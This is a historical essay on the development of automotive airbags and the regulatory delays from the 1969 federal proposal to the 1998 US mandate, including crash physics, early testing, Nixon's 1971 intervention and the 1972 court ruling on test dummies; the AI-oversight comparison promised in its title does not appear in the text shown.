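# Automotive airbags from the first patents to the US mandate, and what the delay implies for costly AI oversight

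## What was required in 1998, and how long was the delay?

An airbag is a folded bag that fills with gas within a few hundredths of a second when a sensor detects a crash, so that a person thrown forward lands on a cushion instead of the steering wheel or dashboard. Since 1 September 1998, US law has required manufacturers to install one in front of the driver and one in front of the front passenger in every new car and nearly every new light truck. John Hetrick of Newport, Pennsylvania, had applied for a patent on an inflatable cushion for cars in August 1952 (*Safety cushion assembly for automotive vehicles*, Google Patents). Federal regulators first proposed an airbag rule in 1969, and a few hundred cars with airbags were on American roads by 1972.

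The delay was 46 years, 29 years or about 25 years, depending on the starting point. The choice matters because nobody had a working airbag for much of the 46 years.

### The second collision

For the first half of the twentieth century, most people who worked on road safety blamed crashes on drivers' mistakes and tried to prevent them with better roads, stricter policing and driving lessons. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) describes how doctors and engineers overturned that view. (Albaum was an officer of a car insurer that backed airbag rules, and doesn't claim to be neutral.) One of them was Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash in the First World War and wanted to know why. His research group at Cornell helped the Indiana State Police collect crash data. Their 1952 report linked most fatal rural crashes to people being thrown out of the car. Most of those killed inside the car had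 struck a door, the steering assembly or the windshield.

When a car hits something, the occupant keeps travelling at the car's old speed and, a moment later, hits the inside of the car. William Haddon and James Goddard, two public health doctors, called this impact, which causes the injuries, the second collision. It is predictable, so engineers can design for it even though nobody can prevent every first collision.

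Seat belts are one good way to protect people in a crash. Volvo studied 28,000 Swedish crashes and found no deaths below 60 mph among people wearing its lap-and-shoulder belts, while unbelted people had died at speeds as low as 12 mph. But most Americans did not wear belts. Carmakers had fitted lap belts in front seats as standard since the start of 1964, yet estimates of use in the late 1960s ran at 15 to 20 percent. About a third of motorists said they buckled up, but observers who looked into cars found that a fifth did. Belt use was no higher in 1983, when it was 14 percent nationally, according to NHTSA's *Third Report to Congress*.

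Haddon distinguished between active and passive safety measures, an idea that *Background Manual On The Occupant Restraint Issue* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 1978) dates to 1961. An active measure works only if the person at risk does something, usually repeatedly, while a passive measure works regardless. Boiling your own drinking water is active, for example, while a purified public supply is passive. Likewise, a seat belt that must be buckled is active and an airbag is passive. A "passive restraint" (officials later preferred "automatic") is any crash protection that needs no action from the occupant. In practice that meant an airbag or an automatic belt, which moves into place by itself.

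Airbags were appealing because they could also protect people who didn't wear seat belts. *Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt*, a 1982 paper from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives about 50 percent as a reasonable estimate of how much wearing a belt cuts the risk of death. If 15 percent of people wear one, belts prevent about 7 or 8 percent of the deaths that would otherwise occur. The same paper cites a federal estimate of 40 percent for an airbag alone. Other estimates for the airbag went as low as 25 percent, but even that is more protection than an unworn belt gives.

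But the comparison depends almost entirely on belt use. Given the 50 and 40 percent figures, belts alone would match airbags alone once 80 percent of people wore them. Anyone who thought Americans could be persuaded or compelled to wear belts could reasonably doubt that the country needed airbags, and carmakers would argue this for years. The calculation also treats belts and airbags as alternatives, although a car can have both.

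### What the 1966 Act asked of a safety standard

Road deaths rose from 38,000 a year at the start of the 1960s to 53,000 in 1966, by Albaum's figures. They were still at 46,300 in 1982, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's airbag ruling, *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983). Until 1966 the federal government set no safety standards for cars sold to the public. That year, the U.S. Congress unanimously passed the *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966*, which ordered the executive branch to write some.

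Each standard had to be "practicable", make motor vehicles safer where they needed it, and use "objective" terms. The U.S. Code's section on *Standards* still contains these three requirements, in almost the same words as the 1966 Act. Congress also defined a standard as a minimum level of *performance*.

"Practicable" was the vaguest of these words. The House committee wanted regulators to weigh technological ability and economic factors. The Senate committee wanted safety to be the overriding consideration, though it also expected regulators to consider cost, feasibility and lead time. Neither committee explained how much cost was too much, so a carmaker that thought airbags were too expensive or not ready could present its complaint as a legal objection.

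"Objective" means that a manufacturer must be able to run a test and know whether the car passes. In a crash test, that depends on the dummy. A federal appeals court upheld the basic passive restraint requirement in 1972 but sent it back because the agency had not specified the dummy precisely enough.

A performance standard sets a required result, such as a limit on the forces recorded by a crash-test dummy, and leaves the means to the manufacturer. Industry and its critics both liked this approach, but it was hard to carry out. The first version of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208, the rule on protecting occupants, required seat belts because researchers did not yet know enough to write the rule in terms of forces on the body. When regulators later did write it that way, they gave up control over which device carmakers used. A carmaker could meet the rule with an airbag or an automatic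 belt, including a detachable one that the owner could leave unhooked.

Many of the bill's supporters believed that regulators should push technology beyond what was already available, and that passive protection should come before active. Albaum finds that Congress did not clearly endorse either idea anywhere in the legislative history.

The procedural clauses look dull and turned out to matter a good deal:

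- A standard normally had to take effect between 180 days and one year after the order, but regulators could set another date if they published a good reason.
- Anyone whom an order would harm had 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court.
- The ordinary rules of administrative procedure applied to revoking a standard as well as to issuing one.
- States could not keep a different standard on the same aspect of performance.
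- Meeting a federal standard did not exempt a manufacturer from liability under common law.

Fines were $1,000 per violation, with a ceiling of $400,000 for a related series, which was small compared with the roughly $1.7 billion General Motors had earned in 1964. The main threat was that a court could stop the sale of cars that failed to comply.

### Who was involved

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the US Department of Transportation (DOT), wrote the standards, and Haddon was its first head. The main domestic carmakers were General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. General Motors and Ford helped develop airbags but later opposed rules requiring passive restraints. Eaton, Yale & Towne did more than any other supplier to promote the airbag, and demonstrated one to the agency in 1968. Car insurers, who paid for the injuries, came to see federal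 safety rules as a way to hold down premiums, and IIHS, which Haddon later ran, supported their case with data. The best-known consumer advocate was Ralph Nader, whose 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* had described an inflatable restraint as the better successor to the belt.

### The dates

Many of the dates below come from NHTSA's summary of the rule's history in the Federal Register (2000). The final deadlines come from the statute, *Automatic occupant crash protection and seat belt use*, in the U.S. Code.

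| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 1952 | Hetrick files his patent application | Google Patents |
| 1957 | Ford begins airbag experiments | IIHS |
| 1964 | Eaton, Yale & Towne begins development | IIHS |
| 9 September 1966 | The federal safety Act becomes law | U.S. Congress |
| 2 July 1969 | NHTSA publishes its first airbag notice | Federal Register |
| 1971 | NHTSA requires passive restraints, for 1976 models | Federal Register |
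| June 1972 | Field test begins with 831 airbag-equipped Mercurys | IIHS |
| February 1973 | General Motors completes 1,000 airbag-equipped Chevrolets | IIHS |
| 1974–76 models | General Motors builds 10,062 more airbag cars | IIHS |
| July 1977 | DOT again requires passive restraints | Federal Register |
| October 1981 | NHTSA rescinds the requirement | Federal Register |
| 24 June 1983 | The Supreme Court rules against the rescission | U.S. Supreme Court |
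| 1984 | DOT requires passive restraints of any type, phased in from 1987 models | Federal Register |
| 18 December 1991 | Congress requires airbags by name | U.S. Code |
| 1 September 1996 | Airbags compulsory in 95 percent of each maker's new cars | U.S. Code |
| 1 September 1997 | All new cars; 80 percent of new light trucks | U.S. Code |
| 1 September 1998 | All new light trucks | U.S. Code |

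### Three lags

The statute required airbags in all cars made after 31 August 1997 and all light trucks made after 31 August 1998, so 1998 is the end point only for trucks. NHTSA's report to Congress gives the same start dates, September 1997 and September 1998, and the agency's later history gives them as model years 1998 and 1999. Summaries tend to merge the two dates. For example, Kratzke (1995) writes in *Regulatory History of Automatic Crash Protection in FMVSS 208* that both kinds of vehicle needed airbags "as of 1998". Light trucks here include pickups, vans, small buses and what are now called SUVs, up to 8,500 pounds fully loaded and 5,500 pounds empty, with exceptions for walk-in vans and vehicles built only for the Postal Service.

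September 1998 came 46 years after Hetrick's application. That figure is the most striking measure of the delay but the weakest evidence of obstruction, because the 17 years before the first federal notice mostly reflect the time invention took and how little anyone was spending on it. Hetrick's design used a sliding weight to open a valve on a tank of compressed air. Ford's engineers, working on the idea in 1957, found that they had about 40 milliseconds between the crash and the occupant's impact with the interior, and they had neither a trigger nor a gas source that would work in that time. Serious development did not begin until about 1964. Nader complained that Ford and General Motors had dropped their early work and would not even discuss it with outside scientists. That may be a fair charge of neglect, but the companies were not resisting a requirement, because none existed yet.

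The 29 years from that notice in July 1969 to September 1998 include both the time needed to develop the airbag and the delay caused by resistance to it. The agency first proposed a deadline of 1 January 1972, which was optimistic for a device that no carmaker had yet sold. Albaum repeats two guesses, reported by *The New York Times* in January 1968, about when the airbag would be ready. Eaton's spokesman hoped for three or four years, while Ford's thought ten more likely. By Ford's more cautious guess, the airbag would have been ready in 1978, 20 years before September 1998. Carmakers would still have needed some of those 20 years to redesign their whole range, and Congress allowed nearly seven years between the 1991 statute and the deadline for the last trucks.

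The third count starts from the first airbag cars built for the road, and gives 26 years from the Mercurys of June 1972, or a little over 25 from the Chevrolets that General Motors finished the following February. Each figure drops by a year if the count stops at the 1997 deadline for cars. Of the three counts, this one best measures resistance, because people were already driving cars with airbags. It is still an upper bound, because some of the time went on lawsuits, ordinary lead time, and reasonable questions about the technology. The early airbag cars numbered only about 12,000, and nearly all were large, at a time when Americans were moving to smaller ones. Carmakers also warned, correctly, that an inflating bag might hurt an out-of-position occupant, someone sitting too close to it.

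All three counts end when airbags became compulsory, which was after they became common. By the early 1990s most of the industry was already moving to airbags, so the last few years of delay did buyers relatively little harm. The earlier years were worse, because General Motors stopped building airbag cars after the 1976 models and manufacturers did not install airbags in significant numbers again until the mid-1980s. For most of a decade, Americans could hardly find a new car with an airbag.

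## What had to be invented before an airbag could work?

John Hetrick sketched his airbag in the spring of 1952, a few hours after swerving into a ditch to avoid a rock. He and his wife had both thrown out their hands to keep their seven-year-old daughter off the dashboard. In an interview for Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags*, he also recalled repairing a Navy torpedo in 1944, when compressed air escaped and blew its canvas cover up to the ceiling. He had seen a bag fill almost instantly and assumed that one could do the same in a car, but it took other people about twenty years to make that work.

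### The patents of the 1950s

Hetrick's patent, granted on 18 August 1953, describes a purely mechanical device. The sensor is a weight on rollers, held at one end of a cylinder by a spring. When the car slows sharply, the weight rolls forward against the spring and pulls a piston with it. The piston acts as a valve, and its movement lets air flow from a tank through branching pipes to the cushions. A catch then locks the weight forward so that the valve stays open.

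Hetrick's patent, available on Google Patents, also covers upkeep. The owner could fill the tank from an ordinary service-station pump, and a relief valve protected the pipes from overfilling. One cushion clipped to the horn ring of the steering wheel, and the other two sat on the instrument panel and the glove compartment door. After a crash or a false alarm, the driver reset the system by pulling two knobs on the dashboard. Hetrick wanted a cheap accessory that would fit any make of car. He also wanted it to go off under heavy braking, which would have hit many drivers in the face with a cushion while they were trying to stop. He promised "instantaneous inflation" but gave no figure for the time or the pressure.

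Walter Linderer, an engineer in Munich, had applied for a similar patent in October 1951, ten months before Hetrick. *Airbag* (2021), published by Germany's patent office, the Deutsches Patent- und Markenamt, describes a design in which a hard enough blow to the bumper closes an electrical contact, which opens the valve on a tank of compressed air. The electrical signal improved on a rolling weight, but the gas supply was the same.

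Others soon followed. Albaum lists a 1953 filing by R.W. Hodges for a bag stored in the instrument panel, a 1955 filing by H.A. Bertrand for bags to restrain everyone in the car, and P.M. Maxwell's 1955 patent on a trigger. Assen Jordanoff also sketched an airbag for aircraft in March 1952. The idea was evidently not the hard part, since so many people came up with it separately.

### About 40 milliseconds

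Suppose a car hits a concrete wall at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, and its front end crushes by 0.6 metres. If it slows at a constant rate, its deceleration is v²/2d = 13.4²/(2 × 0.6), or about 150 m/s². That is roughly 15 times gravity, and the car stops in about 90 milliseconds.

An occupant without a belt keeps moving at 13.4 m/s while the car slows down around them. Relative to the dashboard, they move forward by ½at², so they have moved 12.5 cm when t = √(2 × 0.125/150), or about 41 milliseconds after the car touches the wall. If the bag has to be full by then and takes 30 milliseconds to fill, only about 11 milliseconds remain for sensing the crash. (Engineers later turned this into a rule of thumb: the sensor must fire 30 milliseconds before the occupant has moved 5 inches.)

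The bag has to be ready that early so that the occupant can use the remaining space to slow down. If the dashboard is 60 cm away, an unprotected passenger reaches it after about 90 milliseconds, just as the car comes to rest, and hits it at the full 30 mph. Invention & Technology also puts this second collision at about 90 milliseconds. Albaum describes Ford's 40 milliseconds as the time until the occupant hits the interior, but it makes more sense as the deadline for filling the bag.

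The calculation assumes that the car slows at a constant rate. In a real crash, the soft metal at the front gives way first, so the deceleration usually starts low and climbs, which gives the occupant more time but gives the sensor less to detect in the first few milliseconds. The calculation also ignores friction with the seat and any bracing by the occupant, and it assumes that the occupant starts out sitting well back. Hard braking before a crash can throw an unbelted person forward before the sensor detects anything.

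Even so, it shows that Hetrick's design was too slow. In 11 milliseconds his weight would roll about 9 millimetres, assuming no friction and no spring. The real weight had to push against a spring and drag a tightly sealed piston, and then the air still had to get from the tank to the cushions.

Pressure was a problem too. A passenger bag of the late 1960s held 9 to 10 cubic feet at about 2 psi above atmospheric pressure. If a service-station pump delivers 100 psi, a tank filled from it would need to hold about 46 litres to inflate that bag. At 3,500 psi, 1.3 litres would be enough. (Both figures ignore the cooling of the gas as it expands, so real tanks would have to be larger.) To find out how fast stored gas could fill a bag, Ford's researchers timed the inflation of rubber life rafts. The rafts filled slowly enough to support colleagues who thought inflating a bag in 40 milliseconds was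 impossible.

### Sensor, gas and bag

A detonating valve that the US Army had developed at White Sands Proving Ground made stored gas a serious option in 1966. Ford and the supplier Eaton, Yale & Towne built a system that stored nitrogen in a vessel at 3,500 psi. The sensor triggered a detonator about as powerful as a .22 rifle shell. The detonator opened the vessel, and the nitrogen rushed through a tube into a folded nylon bag.

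This worked, but it was bulky. The bottle in Eaton's 1970 system was the size of a fire extinguisher, according to Zwischengas' *Von den Anfängen des Airbag* (2012). A bottle that size fits behind a dashboard but not inside a steering wheel.

The alternative was to make the gas on the spot by burning something. Ford and Eaton had avoided this because of the heat and toxic fumes. Chrysler tried black powder, and the Olin Corporation built a prototype that ran on a thimbleful of explosive propellant. Commercial Motor's *Safety cushion inflation system* (1969) reported that Olin's device filled a 1-cubic-foot pillow in 40 to 50 milliseconds. That is too slow by the calculation above, and the pillow was less than half the size of a typical driver's bag of the 1990s, which held 2.3 cubic feet and filled in 30 milliseconds.

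Sodium azide, a compound of sodium and nitrogen, became the standard propellant. Heat from an igniter breaks it down into sodium metal and nitrogen gas (2NaN₃ → 2Na + 3N₂). About 115 grams would make enough nitrogen to fill that driver's bag at room temperature, but somewhat less is needed because the gas comes out hot. A screen cools the gas and catches the cinders.

Sources differ on who deserves credit for the propellant. Invention & Technology credits researchers at Thiokol, who began experimenting with solid rocket propellants in 1968, while MadeHow's *Air Bag* credits John Pietz, a chemist at Talley Defense Systems, who mixed sodium azide with a metal oxide that same year. People were still debating azide's health hazards in 1979, when Buckheit and Fan argued in *Sodium Azide* for judging them in comparison with those of other chemicals used in cars.

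The sensor had to detect a crash quickly without triggering falsely. In the model crash, the car has lost less than 4 mph after 11 milliseconds, and the sensor has to distinguish a wall from a pothole based on that small change in speed. Eaton's 1970 sensor responded only to strong, sustained deceleration and did not respond to anything below 11 km/h.

In 1969 Allen Breed, a mechanical engineer in New Jersey, designed a crash sensor that cost five dollars and used mechanisms from time-delay fuzes for munitions. A magnet holds back a steel ball in a smooth tube. In a crash, the ball breaks free and slides along the tube until it closes an electrical contact. Air in the tube slows the ball, so it reaches the contact only if the deceleration lasts longer than a short jolt. Gold plating keeps the contacts from corroding over years without a crash. Later systems also required a second "safing"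 sensor, usually in the passenger compartment, to close before the bag could inflate.

Some engineers hoped to avoid the 11-millisecond limit by detecting the crash before it happened. Toyota announced plans for a radar sensor in 1970, and General Motors thought radar could solve many of the airbag's other problems. It probably would have, because a bag can fill more gently when it has more time. But papers at a 1972 conference still described detecting a crash at a distance as an unsolved problem.

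The bag also needed vents, because a sealed bag would throw the occupant back like a beach ball. As the occupant pressed into the bag, gas escaped through the vents and carried energy away. In a typical driver's bag of the 1990s, this took about 45 milliseconds. The way the bag is folded also matters, since it helps determine where the fabric goes first and what it hits on the way.

Protecting the driver was a separate problem from protecting the passenger. The bag and its inflator had to fit in the hub of a turning steering wheel, and the driver sits closer to that wheel than a passenger sits to the dashboard. In early tests at Wayne State University, Professor Lawrence Patrick used a bag the same size as the steering wheel, and the body of a 76-year-old man sustained fractures, though not life-threatening ones.

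But the driver's bag also had less to do, because the steering column could collapse and absorb energy, and padding below the dashboard could hold the knees. In the system that General Motors later sold, the column and knee restraints took up 85 percent of the driver's forward momentum, and the bag mainly spread the load over the head and chest. A small azide inflator fitted in the steering wheel's hub. Other companies worked on similar designs. *Automatically inflatable gas cushion for the protection of the passengers of vehicles* (Schiesterl and Wulf, 1976), a Daimler-Benz patent, describes a gas-generator cushion that could sit in a hollow of the steering wheel.

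### What the tests found

Ford soon dropped its 1957 project, probably partly because its executives blamed a fall in sales on their advertising of safety features in 1956.

Carl Clark, at the Martin company, avoided the timing problem by inflating the bags before the crash. NASA was paying him to study how to protect people in spacecraft and aircraft, and he ran a 160 mph crash test of a grounded DC-7 airliner. The results were inconclusive because the instruments failed. The dummies with airbags did better than the unprotected ones, though, whose heads came off. Clark suggested a similar device for cars in a paper for the 1964 Stapp conference on car crashes. When he showed Congress a film of his work in 1966, he said that rapid inflation and deflation still had to be developed.

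Eaton had begun work in 1964 under the engineer David Peter Hass. Hass had written his master's thesis on airbags at Chrysler's engineering institute in 1955 and was then assigned to work on transmissions. By April 1966 Eaton was testing a pre-inflated bag, and Ford joined the project.

The best-known experiment of this period, reported in *Experimental Impact Protection with Advanced Automotive Restraint Systems* (Snyder, Young and Snow, 1967), used baboons on a crash sled to compare Eaton's airbag with an experimental shoulder harness. The 1969 edition, *Experimental impact protection with advanced restraint systems*, reports thirteen runs with eleven adult female baboons. Animals with airbags survived impacts of up to 57 g without gross injury, while 40 g was fatal in the harness. (Invention & Technology mistakenly calls the harness a conventional seat belt.) The experiment was small.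 It showed that an airbag could cushion a body well, but it didn't test whether one could inflate in time, because the bags were full before the sled stopped.

Ford and Eaton reported on 42 sled tests and one barrier crash in a January 1968 paper. Some tests used pre-inflated bags and others used bags triggered by a sensor. Head and chest decelerations fell by 40 to 50 percent, and the engineers described levels of survivability "unapproached by any other known restraint system". However, they had concentrated on the right front passenger, and they still wanted that passenger to wear a lap belt because a deflated bag would not help in a rollover or a second impact.

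Tests with volunteers followed. In one set at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, 91 people sat in a Rambler while an oversized bag went off. Robert Carter of NHTSA told a public meeting in August 1969 that none had suffered eardrum damage or pain, and that the worst injury in 40 sled tests with people was a bloody nose. By 1972 volunteers had ridden sleds into General Motors airbags at over 30 mph without serious injury.

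Carter was a little too optimistic about the noise. An airbag in a small car produced about 160 decibels, which is louder than a shotgun. According to Zwischengas, a German motoring magazine reported in 1970 that about two thirds of the test subjects recovered from the noise within a day and all but 5 percent within a week. That is reassuring about permanent deafness, but it implies that the noise did at least temporary harm. Another, NHTSA-funded study estimated that up to 30 percent of occupants would lose some hearing if every front and rear bag inflated at once.

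At the same August 1969 meeting, Stuart Frey, Ford's chief body engineer, took the audience outside to watch an airbag inflate. He pushed the button, but the airbag didn't inflate, which amused the national press. Two more units, both from another supplier, failed in tests or demonstrations in the spring of 1972, one because of a faulty crimp and the other because of bad soldering.

These failures show why engineers worried about reliability, though they are weak evidence about whether airbags could work. An airbag may sit unused for ten years and then has to work the first time. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 10,000 will fail, an engineer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. General Motors made a similar statistical argument in 1970 for long-term testing in large numbers. The argument was good, but a company that didn't want to sell airbags could use it indefinitely,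 because only large-scale production would supply enough airbags to test.

### Children close to the bag

A bag that crosses 30 cm in 30 milliseconds moves at an average of 22 mph. This does no harm if the bag is full by the time the occupant reaches it, but the bag will hit a child who is already leaning on the dashboard. Carmakers knew about this danger before any of them had sold an airbag.

Out-of-position occupants were on the agenda when Eaton, NHTSA and the carmakers met in July 1968. At the August 1969 meeting, General Motors described a test with a dummy the size of a six-year-old resting against the instrument panel. The bag had blown the dummy back with lethal force. Ford's tests that summer and autumn gave a similar result for a standing child with its face near the bag. Ford changed the shape of the bag, which seemed to solve the problem but made the instrument panel deform more.

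At the 1972 conference, Patrick reported on experiments for General Motors in which he tied baboons out of position as stand-ins for small children. The inflating bag could seriously injure or kill them. In response, General Motors engineers reported at the same conference that they had varied the rate of inflation, used a porous fabric that let some gas through, and stored the bag low in the instrument panel so that it unrolled instead of punching straight out. Tests with dummies of three-year-olds, sitting and standing out of position, gave favourable results.

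This attempt was serious and promising, but it covered only one company's design and a limited set of positions. Dummies were also poor substitutes for children. General Motors had admitted in 1970 that its test dummy could not measure forces on the neck, and the official dummy that a federal court faulted in 1972 had too stiff a neck. So by 1972 engineers had a plausible way to reduce the danger but no good way to measure how much remained, and airbags did later kill children on the road.

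### When was the airbag ready?

In August 1970, when NHTSA was proposing a deadline of January 1973, the carmakers told the agency what they thought they could do. Albaum gives their answers:

| Company | Date offered | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Renault | January 1974 | Front passengers; other seats a year later |
| General Motors | 1975 models | Standard equipment |
| Ford | January 1975 | An option for front passengers in all cars and light trucks |
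| Chrysler | 1975 | The proposed standard |
| Volkswagen and the Japanese makers | January 1975 | Front passengers only |
| American Motors | 1976 models | Front passengers |

These companies were asking for more time, so they had reason to name late dates, but they also risked little in 1970 by making a promise about 1975. General Motors had declared in May that it could not say when its system would be ready for volume production. By late June it had a detailed timetable, and it did not explain what had changed. Still, the dates fit the technical record fairly well. Patrick (1970), in *The biomechanical development of injury-attenuating motor vehicle design*, called the air cushion probably the most promising of the experimental restraints. He had told the 1969 meeting that it was not yet ready for cars but would be in use within a few years.

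For drivers of large cars, the technology was ready for limited sale by about 1973 or 1974, when General Motors was building its first cars with bags for the driver and passengers. That date is closer to Eaton's guess of 1968 than to Ford's, but NHTSA was wrong to say in 1969 that the airbag was in its final stages of development.

The date is about the same for adult passengers in large cars but much later for children in the front seat. It's hard to argue that the airbags of the 1970s were ready for children, though an unbelted child was also in great danger without one.

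Airbags were harder to fit in small cars, which have less metal to crush. If the car in the earlier calculation crushes by 0.4 metres instead of 0.6, its deceleration rises to about 224 m/s², and the occupant has moved 12.5 cm after 33 milliseconds. A bag that takes 30 milliseconds to fill leaves only 3 for sensing the crash. Volkswagen's engineers raised this problem in 1972 and turned to an automatic belt. Engineers could overcome it by making the bag fill faster or placing the sensor further forward, but faster bags are more dangerous to anyone close to them. Ford offered a driver's airbag in a compact car, the Tempo, for the 1986 model year. That is the latest plausible date for when driver's airbags became workable in compact cars, and a company that had kept working on the problem through the 1970s might well have solved it sooner.

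So of the 29 years between the first federal notice and the final deadline, engineering accounts for about five years of the wait for airbags in large cars and up to about 16 in compact cars.

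## How was the requirement postponed from 1969 to 1980?

By the early 1970s engineers had airbags that worked for adults in large cars, but the rule NHTSA first planned for January 1972 had still not taken effect at the end of 1980. Officials kept postponing it for changing reasons. At first carmakers needed time. Then a president intervened, a court objected to a test dummy, and two Secretaries of Transportation disagreed about what the public would accept.

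### The first 19 months

NHTSA's notice of July 1969 gave carmakers two and a half years, and all of them asked for more time. The agency took ten months to respond, partly because it had no permanent head for much of that period. Albaum reports that some candidates refused to be considered because the post ranked below that of the highway administrator. John Volpe, President Nixon's Secretary of Transportation, also wanted someone well disposed towards airbags. He chose Douglas Toms, the director of motor vehicles in Washington State.

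In May 1970 Toms proposed a new deadline of 1 January 1973. He gave carmakers an extra year but in return required passive protection in every seat, in frontal crashes, side crashes and rollovers. The agency wrote that any delay beyond the earliest practicable date would be "unconscionable". At the time nobody had an established way of meeting the side-crash test.

The final rule of November 1970 moved the front-seat deadline to 1 July 1973 and the rear-seat deadline to a year later. It also dropped the requirement for seat belts, mainly because so few people wore them. The carmakers all petitioned for changes. In March 1971 NHTSA issued a fuller version of the rule, which moved the front-seat deadline to 15 August 1973, when factories switched to the new model year anyway. Carmakers had until August 1975 to protect people in the rear seats and in rollovers.

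It's hard to blame anyone much for these first 19 months of delay, because NHTSA had started with an unrealistic date and corrected it in response to mostly reasonable complaints. But the carmakers still objected. Chrysler said it could not meet the August 1973 date and did not know when it could. Chrysler, Ford and American Motors asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. In June 1971 Ford also ran an advertisement in the *Washington Post* and some national magazines, arguing that airbags were at best as good as seat belts when people wore them.

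### The Oval Office, April 1971

Ford had already taken its case to President Nixon. Its chairman, Henry Ford II, and its president, Lee Iacocca, met Nixon and John Ehrlichman, his assistant for domestic affairs, in the Oval Office on the morning of 27 April 1971. PBS's *Nixon & Detroit* (2002) explains that the passive restraint rule was then at the top of NHTSA's agenda and had Volpe's strong support.

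Nixon began by assuring his visitors that they could talk to him "in complete confidence", according to the National Archives transcript on the website of PBS's *Rollover*, but he was secretly taping them. The Nixon Library's *Automobile Safety and Air Bag Transcript* records that archivists later transcribed the tape under a court order in a lawsuit against General Motors.

Henry Ford complained at length about pollution controls. Iacocca then raised the cost of safety rules, especially airbags. Nixon answered that the country could not have "a completely safe society", said he would see what he could do about airbags, and told Ehrlichman to talk to Volpe. An aide's note written two days later quotes Nixon's comment on the safety paragraph of his briefing paper: "No! John, let's not go crazy on this!" The Miller Center's log of a taped conversation that afternoon between Nixon and his chief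 of staff, H. R. Haldeman, lists Volpe, a seat belt requirement and its cost among the topics.

Albaum pieced together what happened next from White House memos and Ehrlichman's sworn testimony from 1994. According to Ehrlichman, Nixon told him to order Volpe to stop the airbag regulations. Volpe "strenuously objected" and said he would have to hear it from the president himself. He had already sent Nixon a memo defending the rule on 28 April, and in May he sent a handwritten letter saying the president was making a serious mistake. The day after that letter, Nixon met James Roche, the chairman of General Motors, who warned him that airbags going off by accident could cause crashes. Volpe eventually got his meeting, and Nixon told him he would not reverse the decision.

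A memo from the time supports this testimony, which would be weak evidence alone because it was given 23 years later. On 9 August 1971 Peter Flanigan, another White House aide, reminded Nixon that he and Ehrlichman had told Volpe, "on your direction", to take no action that would make airbags mandatory. They had also asked for Toms to stop discussing airbags in public.

Volpe then negotiated with the carmakers. In a memo of 31 August he told Flanigan that Ford and Chrysler wanted permission to use ordinary belts with an ignition interlock, a device that stops the car from starting until the people in front buckle up. They expected to prove that this would save as many lives as passive restraints, so that the airbag requirement would eventually disappear. Volpe's department disagreed, but he thought a delay would allow time to build production lines and make the lawsuit pointless. Nixon first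 approved a deadline of the 1977 model year, then moved it up to 1976 at Volpe's request. Flanigan assured him that the carmakers found the rule "entirely acceptable", although "for political purposes" they would say publicly that they wanted a later date.

On 1 October 1971, NHTSA published a notice allowing carmakers to put off passive restraints until 15 August 1975 if they fitted belts with interlocks from August 1973. The agency cited no research on whether interlocks worked, because there wasn't any. It acknowledged that carmakers could meet the 1973 date for passive restraints in all their models only at severe financial cost. That was a fair point, but readers of the notice had no way to learn that the president had ordered a retreat. Ralph Nader sued to make Volpe publish his correspondence with the White House, but a court refused to order it.

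### Who thought of the interlock?

A popular version of this story holds Ford responsible. Mother Jones' *Ultimate Fix* (1977) says that Henry Ford II persuaded Chrysler's president, Lynn Townsend, to support the interlock in late 1970, and that the two then presented it to Nixon. Nader and Representative John Moss, a California Democrat who supported airbags, likewise said that after Ford's visit Ehrlichman had ordered the department to accept the interlock.

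The records don't support that much. Neither Ford nor Iacocca mentions an interlock in the intelligible part of the tape, though the transcribers could not make out much of what Nixon said about passive restraints. Albaum found no evidence that the head of Chrysler attended this round of meetings. Nader quoted Toms from an interview, but only about the delay, not the interlock.

Companies other than Ford also suggested an interlock. Seat belt manufacturers proposed one at a public meeting in June 1970, and Peugeot, Renault and the belt maker Takata also raised the idea that year. Ford announced in August 1970 that it was developing one. NHTSA considered the idea and rejected it in September because it thought interlocks were inconvenient and possibly unsafe. Ford then pressed for it repeatedly in 1971.

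The documents show that Nixon ordered a halt and later approved a package containing the interlock, but not that anyone in the White House suggested the interlock. Albaum thinks it most likely emerged during the department's negotiations with the carmakers, as a way to grant a delay while still doing something about belt use. That seems right, because Ford was its main promoter among the American companies and Volpe's memo shows that Chrysler was also using it to bargain, although both Chrysler and General Motors opposed it once NHTSA formally proposed it.

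### A dummy that nobody could build twice

The carmakers continued their lawsuit, which General Motors had not joined. On 5 December 1972, the Sixth Circuit ruled against them on most points in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation*.

The manufacturers had argued that the agency could require only devices that were already developed well enough to install. Judge John Peck, writing for the court, replied that the agency could then never require an improvement until manufacturers had made it voluntarily, which was the situation Congress had passed the 1966 Act to end. He also noted that the industry's trade association had asked Congress to tie safety standards to the manufacturers' pace of innovation, and that a House committee had refused.

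The agency could not demand the impossible or put a manufacturer out of business, but it could set a standard that companies could meet only by spending more on safety research. Lawyers now call this kind of rule technology-forcing.

The court also let the agency prefer passive restraints to belts, because weighing the merits of each was the agency's job. The judges found that neither was better in every kind of crash, but few people wore belts, and use was projected to reach no more than 60 percent even with laws or devices to encourage it.

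The carmakers won in court on the issue of the test dummy. The 1966 Act required standards to be objective, and the court took this to mean that a test must give identical results when repeated under identical conditions. Standard 208 relied on a Society of Automotive Engineers dummy specification that was meant only as a guide for researchers. Two laboratories could follow it faithfully and build quite different dummies. The neck could be very stiff, very flexible or anything in between, which affected the forces on the head. The specification also left too much freedom in how to build the chest and head.

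These differences could easily decide whether a car passed. The limit for the chest was 60 times the force of gravity, or 60 g, except for very short peaks. The limit for the head was a score of 1,000 on an index that combined deceleration with time. For a steady deceleration, the score is the number of g raised to the power 2.5, multiplied by the duration in seconds. A head that slows at 60 g for 36 milliseconds scores 60^2.5 × 0.036, or about 1,004, almost exactly the limit. If a dummy with a different neck records 72 g over the same time, which is 20 percent higher, the score rises by 58 percent to about 1,580.

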